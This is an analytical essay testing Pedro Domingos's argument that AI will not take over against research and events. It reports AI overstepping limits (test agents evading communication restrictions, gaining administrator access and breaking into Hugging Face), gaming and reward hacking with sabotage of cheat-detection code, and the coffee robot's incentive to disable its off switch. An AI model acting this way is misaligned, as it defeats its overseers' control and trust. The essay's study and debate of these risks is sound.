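Whoever holds a good enough model of someone has power over her, and Domingos didn't want an advertising company to hold it. He proposed a "data bank", which would keep a person's data and use them on her behalf, much as a bank keeps and invests her money. He told Hamilton in *Banking on data* (2016) that it should earn its income from something like a subscription, so that it has no reason to serve anyone else. He also warned about lock-in, because giving up a model for a competitor's "would be like losing your memory" once the model contains more about a person's life than she knows herself.

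For that reason he thought people should be able to move their data as freely as their savings. The comparison is imperfect, because a company can keep a copy of the data a customer moves, as well as everything its model has learned, while a bank no longer has the money she transfers.

His other proposal was the data union. In *The Master Algorithm* he argues that companies can gather and use data far better than individuals can, so people with common interests should join together and bargain over how companies use their data. He didn't want everyone to withhold as much as possible, because sharing brings benefits such as personalised medicine. He told Kelly that in cases like cancer research people have an ethical duty to share.

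### When doubles deal with each other

In the book, a company's model interviews an applicant's model in a fraction of a second. Davis asked why the company would trust the applicant's model to portray her accurately. The data bank makes this problem worse. Domingos wrote in 2018 that its first duty is to ensure that nobody uses the model against its owner's interests. A truthful answer about why she left her last job might harm those interests. An employer would want someone independent to vouch for the model, so the data bank would need to have obligations to employers as well as to her.

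Davis also asked why the company shouldn't hire the double, since it presumably does the same work thousands of times faster. Domingos's later article contains a partial answer, that the double is meant to make choices for its owner, not to live her life. But a model that can answer every question about her work as she would already has much of what it needs to do the work.

Collins made a more general objection, that Domingos gives little thought to what happens when people's algorithms have different objectives, have learned from different data and interact at high speed. For example, a car buyer with a double may save $500 if the dealer has nothing comparable, but the dealer will get one too, and every dollar that one side gains the other loses. Better matching can benefit both people on a date, but applicants for the same job would still be competing for one vacancy. Domingos did write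 in 2018 that everyone's doubles would constantly try to learn models of one another. He presented this as a way of scouting the future, but a dealer's software would also use it to find out the most that a buyer will pay.

### Misuse and misplaced trust

In 2018, Domingos worried most that the people who control AI would misuse it. He thought criminals would gain as much from it as anyone, so society would need AI police to catch them. Authoritarian governments could monitor and restrain their citizens as never before, and he no longer thought it far-fetched that police might arrest people for crimes they were about to commit.

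He had explained to Worrall that an agency may be able to intercept every message in a country but doesn't have enough staff to read them all. Machine learning removes that limit by picking out suspicious messages, even in real time. Domingos added that citizens could use their own algorithms to defeat the surveillance. His case for data unions suggests they would be at a disadvantage, since a state, like a large company, can gather far more data than any individual.

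He also expected inequality while only some people could yet afford doubles. If doubles bargain with one another, as in Collins's objection, people without them will be worse off than before.

The danger he stressed most was trust in machines that don't deserve it. He wrote in 2018 that AI lacks common sense and can mistake a person crossing the street for a windblown plastic bag. It may also take an instruction too literally. In April 2015 he told the campus newspaper that the trouble with computers is that "they're too stupid and they've already taken over the world" (UW CSE, 2015). "Taken over" refers to decisions that learning algorithms were making by then, such as which job applicants an employer noticed and whether a bank approved a loan. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell quoted the book's version of the line in a New York Times article excerpted in *Smart*. She argued that the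 greatest danger of AI is that people will trust it too much and give it too much autonomy without fully knowing its limits.

In the Expresso article, Domingos wrote that he knew of no case in which excessively intelligent AI had caused damage, whereas the damage from AI with too little intelligence was immeasurable. Tests by the firm Artificial Analysis in autumn 2026 suggest that smarter machines would solve only part of this problem. Of the questions a model fails to answer correctly, the firm measures the share it answers wrongly instead of admitting that it doesn't know. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026) reported a rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra, which the firm ranked second overall. *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026) gave rates of 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. Carbon had a higher rate than Argon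 even though it scored nine points higher on the firm's general index.

Suppose two models each get 60 out of 100 questions right. The one that guesses at Astra's rate would also give about 24 wrong answers, compared with about 2 for the one that guesses at Argon's rate. Someone who can't check the answers would do much better with the second model, even though both get the same number right.

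## The argument that AI will not take over, premise by premise

Wrong answers and misuse are the dangers of a tool, and Domingos took both seriously. He didn't think the tool could turn on its users. *The Master Algorithm* gives the reason in a sentence that The Daily Beast quotes: computers, unlike humans, "don't have a will of their own". His 2018 article in Scientific American fills in the rest of the argument, which runs as follows:

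1. People set the goals. An AI algorithm works towards something people have programmed, such as finding the shortest route from a hotel to the airport.
2. The goals stay fixed. The system gets better at its task with experience, but the goal doesn't change, and the system discards any solution that makes no progress towards it.
3. Machines have no will of their own. Intelligence is the ability to solve hard problems, and that doesn't require free will.
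4. People can check the results, both against the goal and against constraints such as the rules of the road.

Domingos concluded that AI will remain an extension of human will, however capable it becomes, and is no more likely to turn on people than your hand is to slap you.

The words "however capable" make this a very strong claim. Domingos's book extends the reassurance to an infinitely powerful computer, so the premise has to hold for more than weak machines such as chess programs, which hardly anyone expects to take over.

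He repeated the argument in March 2021 on *The Hype, the Hope, and the Practical Realities of Artificial Intelligence*, a podcast episode from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank. He gave two reasons not to panic. The first was that human-level AI was still very far away ("We've come a thousand miles, but there's a million more to go"). The second, which he called more subtle but ultimately more important, was that people would stay in control even if human-level AI were imminent, because they determine its objective function. The first reason is much weaker after the progress of 2026, so the argument now depends mostly on the second.

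### Where a drive to dominate would come from

The neuroscientist Anthony Zador and Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Facebook, gave the best support for the claim that machines have no will. In Scientific American's *Don't Fear the Terminator*, they argued that people confuse intelligence with the drive to dominate because the two went together in our own history. Among primates, intelligence helped individuals gain status and reproduce. But intelligence doesn't create the desire for status, any more than horns do. Natural selection produced that desire separately, along with the survival instinct, and AI systems never went through natural selection.

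Zador and LeCun argue that intelligence and dominance-seeking don't always go together in other clever animals. Female Asian elephants live in close cooperative groups without a clear hierarchy, while the males fight for dominance because only the strongest get to mate. The males aren't more intelligent than the females. Zador and LeCun suggest that testosterone predicts dominance-seeking better than intelligence does.

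Ernest Davis rejected most of Domingos's other claims but agreed with him here. In his SIAM News review, he saw no danger of computers developing their own goals and then exterminating or enslaving people. The Daily Beast's reviewer was less reassured, thinking consciousness might be an inevitable by-product of human-level complexity. That objection is weak, because whether a machine is conscious is separate from whether it is dangerous.

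The evolutionary argument works against the idea of a machine that craves power for its own sake, like a film villain. It doesn't rule out a machine that seeks power as a means to something else. Even the argument against the villain needs some care now, because language models didn't evolve but learned from text written by people, who did, and they can imitate what they read.

### A car that must arrive on time

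Domingos himself later gave a good test of the first premise. In 2018 he wrote that AI systems may take instructions too literally, so people should think twice before telling a self-driving car to get them to the airport on time "at all costs".

Suppose the car chooses between two routes. The legal one takes 30 minutes. The other takes 22 minutes but involves two traffic violations. The car picks the route with the lower cost, where

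cost = minutes + penalty × violations.

| Penalty per violation | Cost of legal route | Cost of illegal route | The car |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 ("at all costs") | 30 | 22 | breaks the law |
| 3 | 30 | 28 | breaks the law |
| 5 | 30 | 32 | obeys the law |

A person chose the goal in every row. In the second row, she included a penalty for violations, but the car still broke the law because the penalty was below 4.

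A penalty of 5 is too small if roadworks stretch the legal route to 45 minutes, because the illegal route still comes to 32 and the car takes it. Domingos would probably reply that traffic law should be a constraint, which rules out the illegal route however much faster it is. That fixes this problem, but a constraint covers only what somebody thought to write down, and this one will also hold the car at an empty junction while a passenger is bleeding.

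So people can set a goal without getting what they wanted. Domingos accepts this and treats it as a reason not to trust machines too much. That seems right for a taxi ride, but a more capable system searches through more routes to its goal, including ones its designer never imagined, and so has more chances to find one that the penalties don't cover.

### Goals that nobody wrote

The car at least pursues the goal as written. A trained system may pursue another goal, because training adjusts the system until its behaviour scores well, and several goals can produce the same high-scoring behaviour.

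Langosco and colleagues (2022) demonstrated this in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* with CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character runs and jumps through a level to reach a coin. They rewarded the system for getting the coin. During training the coin was always at the far right of the level, so "get the coin" and "go to the right" earned the same reward. When they moved the coin, the system still jumped over obstacles skilfully, but it often ran past the coin to the end of the level.

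The evaluation function was correct here. The researchers wanted the agent to get the coin and rewarded it for doing so, but it still learned a different goal. The example is small and the remedy is easy, since placing the coin elsewhere in even a small share of the training levels made the mistake much rarer. But the remedy requires knowing which two goals the training has failed to separate.

*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, an Anthropic study from November 2025, describes a more worrying case, in which a language model that learned to cheat on coding tasks also began to misbehave in other ways. The researchers gave the model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tests, then trained it by trial and reward on real coding tasks that they knew allowed such cheating. As they expected, the model learned to make the tests pass without solving the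 problems. At about the same point in training, it also began to do things nobody had rewarded, such as cooperating with malicious users. When asked to work on code for detecting this kind of cheating, it tried to sabotage the code 12% of the time. Ordinary safety training on chat conversations made it behave well in chats, but not when it worked as an agent.

The researchers had arranged for the cheating to happen, so the 12% isn't an estimate for ordinary models. The remedy is more informative than the rate. When they told the model during training that cheating was acceptable on these tasks, it still cheated, but the wider misbehaviour fell by 75 to 90%. The score was the same in both versions, but the new instructions changed what the model learned from being rewarded.

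These experiments undermine the second premise as well as the first. Domingos is right that the goal programmed into the evaluation function stays the same as the system improves, but the experiments show that the system can end up pursuing a different goal.

His 2021 comparison with DNA has the same weakness. He said that DNA controls the plants and animals it builds without understanding them, so people could control machines smarter than themselves. But as Hoel's argument about evolution suggested, genes don't control people very closely.

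### The robot that fetches the coffee

The computer scientist Stuart Russell argued that even if engineers solved all this, a machine that pursued exactly the goal they wrote could still be dangerous. He and LeCun debated this in a public comment thread in 2019, preserved as *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*.

Russell's robot gets a reward only for fetching coffee. A human nearby might switch it off, but the robot has a button that switches off the human. If the reward is 1 and the chance of interference is 1%, the robot's expected reward is 0.99 if it goes straight for the coffee and 1 if it presses the button first. Pressing the button is better whenever the chance of interference is above zero. The robot's goal is still to fetch coffee, and it doesn't hate the human or fear death. Staying switched on is an instrumental goal, which the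 robot pursues because it helps with the coffee.

So the second and third premises can both be true of this robot and the human is still in danger. LeCun didn't dispute the arithmetic. He thought it relevant only in a fantasy world whose engineers are clever enough to build a superintelligent machine and "ridiculously stupid" about its objective. He had five replies:

- The robot has no reason to protect itself once it has delivered the coffee.
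- Nobody sensible would give a very powerful machine an open-ended goal without safeguards.
- Engineers would keep a way of adding new terms to the goal when problems appear.
- Any machine is physically vulnerable. A virus is far less intelligent than a person and can still kill one.
- A second machine built only to stop the first would win, given similar computing power, because specialised machines beat general ones.

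The first reply works for coffee but not for goals that never finish, such as making as much money as possible on the stock market, an example another commenter had given. The second is correct about this robot. With a penalty of 0.02 for harming someone, pressing the button yields 0.98, so the robot leaves the human alone. But it might then lock the human out of the room, unless someone has anticipated that too. Richard Mallah pointed out in the same thread that there are too many such caveats to list, and that companies have strong reasons to sell a system before it is safe enough.

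Russell also used a real example, which LeCun had raised. Facebook had stopped maximising clicks several years earlier, and Russell argued that its engineers weren't stupid, yet they had given the wrong objective to a platform that reached billions of people. LeCun saw the episode as a success, because the company noticed the problem and changed the objective.

Both descriptions are accurate. People could correct the ranking software because it had no way to stop them. But a capable agent has a reason to avoid having its goal rewritten, because it would then do less for the goal it has now. The coffee robot has the same reason to avoid the off switch. Domingos counts fixed goals as a safety feature, but they give the robot a reason to resist being changed or turned off.

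Zador objected on different grounds, asking why anyone should think that disabling the human is the best plan. People might retaliate, or build protector robots at least as well armed as the coffee robot. This is a good objection, and the example can easily include it. If pressing the button brings a 5% chance that somebody stops the robot, the robot's expected reward falls to 0.95, and it does better to leave the human alone. However, the chance of being stopped depends on how capable the robot is. If the robot can reduce that chance below 1%, pressing the button again gives it the higher expected reward.

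(Domingos would remove some of this protection. He said in 2021 that people should try to ban humans in combat, rather than machines, since replacing a soldier with an AI takes somebody out of harm's way. If his premises hold, that would save lives. If they don't, it arms machines that Zador's protector robots might one day have to stop.)

The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, who moderated, guessed that LeCun and Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9% chance of solving the problem while Russell was not. In *Review of Debate on Instrumental Convergence*, Alex Turner, writing as TurnTrout, complained that nobody in the thread had debated the right question: how likely it is that seeking power is the best plan, or that training produces power-seeking. Russell's example can't settle those probabilities, but it proves that the behaviour doesn't require a will of one's own, so the third premise fails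 as a guarantee.

Domingos later faced the same question on the podcast *Machine Learning Street Talk*. According to *Roman Leventov's Shortform*, he replied that maximizing paperclips is silly. Leventov, a critic, thought Domingos had probably misunderstood the question. Leventov also reports Domingos saying that AI should spend half its time optimizing its utility function and the other half learning what that function should be.

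That is very different from the 2018 argument, because a system that is still learning its goal doesn't have a fixed one. It is much closer to Russell's own proposal, in which a machine remains uncertain about what people want and leaves alone things whose value it doesn't know. Domingos's conclusion didn't change, however. In an undated interview, TRT World's *Pedro Domingos is the AI expert urging us to calm down*, he answered the AI safety campaigner Connor Leahy by saying that AI is a tool and not an existential threat.

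### Checking what the machine did

If goals can go wrong in all these ways, much depends on people noticing. In 2021, Domingos gave a technical reason for optimism, saying that AI is about solving NP-complete problems, so people only have to do the easy part, which is checking the answers. A formula with 50 true-or-false variables has about 10¹⁵ possible settings, but anyone can check one of them by working through the formula once. A person could therefore safely use a solver vastly more intelligent than herself.

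This is a good argument for problems that have a precise test, such as AI-written mathematical proofs. But "Is this what we want?" isn't a precise test, as the airport car showed. The argument also depends on the machine handing over an answer and waiting for someone to check it. An agent acts as it works, so it may do damage before anyone checks.

OpenAI found this out in the summer of 2026, when agents it was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Is AI getting out of control?* (Chua, 2026) recounts the events. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents from communicating with one another, but in late June the agents found a flaw in an internal system and set up a message board. On 6 July, OpenAI wiped the system after discovering that the agents had gained administrator access to it. Two days later the agents had another message board, and by 11 July they were discussing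 a way into Hugging Face.

METR, an independent evaluator, investigated and published its findings in August. More than 1,200 agents had taken part, about 700 of them in the attack itself, and they had exchanged over 70,000 files and messages. As far as METR could tell, the agents were mainly trying to learn how the evaluation was scored. The equivalent for the spam filter would be to look for the person's marking scheme instead of sorting the mail.

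People did check, and what they found on 6 July alarmed them enough that they wiped the system, which gave them two more days.

### Literal tools or disobedient systems

Many computer scientists think "rogue" is the wrong word for this behavior. "AI agents did exactly what they were trained to do," Vishal Misra told the Associated Press in *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios* (Ortutay, 2026), adding that the security around them was extremely lax. Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026) called the word an unhelpful anthropomorphism that hides the real issues. On this reading, the agents, like the airport car, pursued an assigned task too literally, and engineers had left the systems around them poorly secured. This reading fits Domingos's 2018 article best.

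The other reading starts from the fact that OpenAI plainly did not want an attack on another company. Ortutay reports that a growing number of researchers think AI could plausibly break away and pursue its own agenda. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in September that a swarm of agents might be able to take over the internet within six to twelve months.

If loose instructions and weak security caused the behaviour, tightening both should stop it. If training gave the agents a goal of scoring well by whatever means, tighter security will help for a while, but the behaviour will come back in another form. The return of the message board after two days fits either explanation, since OpenAI may have left another route open.

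But the first reading is less reassuring than it sounds, because Russell's robot also does exactly what its designers rewarded. People who fear a takeover have only ever had to assume that a machine's training could lead it to do something its makers didn't want, not that the machine would rebel against that training. Misra may be entirely right about the agents, but Domingos's conclusion still wouldn't follow, because a tool that does what it was trained to do has turned out not always to do what its owner wants.

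None of this was a takeover. OpenAI discovered what its agents were doing, and nobody lost lasting control of anything. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) cites the 2026 International AI Safety Report, which concluded that current systems couldn't cause humanity to lose control. To do so, they would have to become much better at planning over long periods, hiding their actions, evading oversight, getting into real-world systems and resisting shutdown. The report came out before the summer, and the agents have since done some of these things, though on a far smaller scale than the report describes.

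In 2023 Domingos wrote that he knew of no case in which too much intelligence in an AI had caused damage. The later break-in at Hugging Face is hard to blame on too little intelligence, because less capable agents would have stayed where OpenAI put them.
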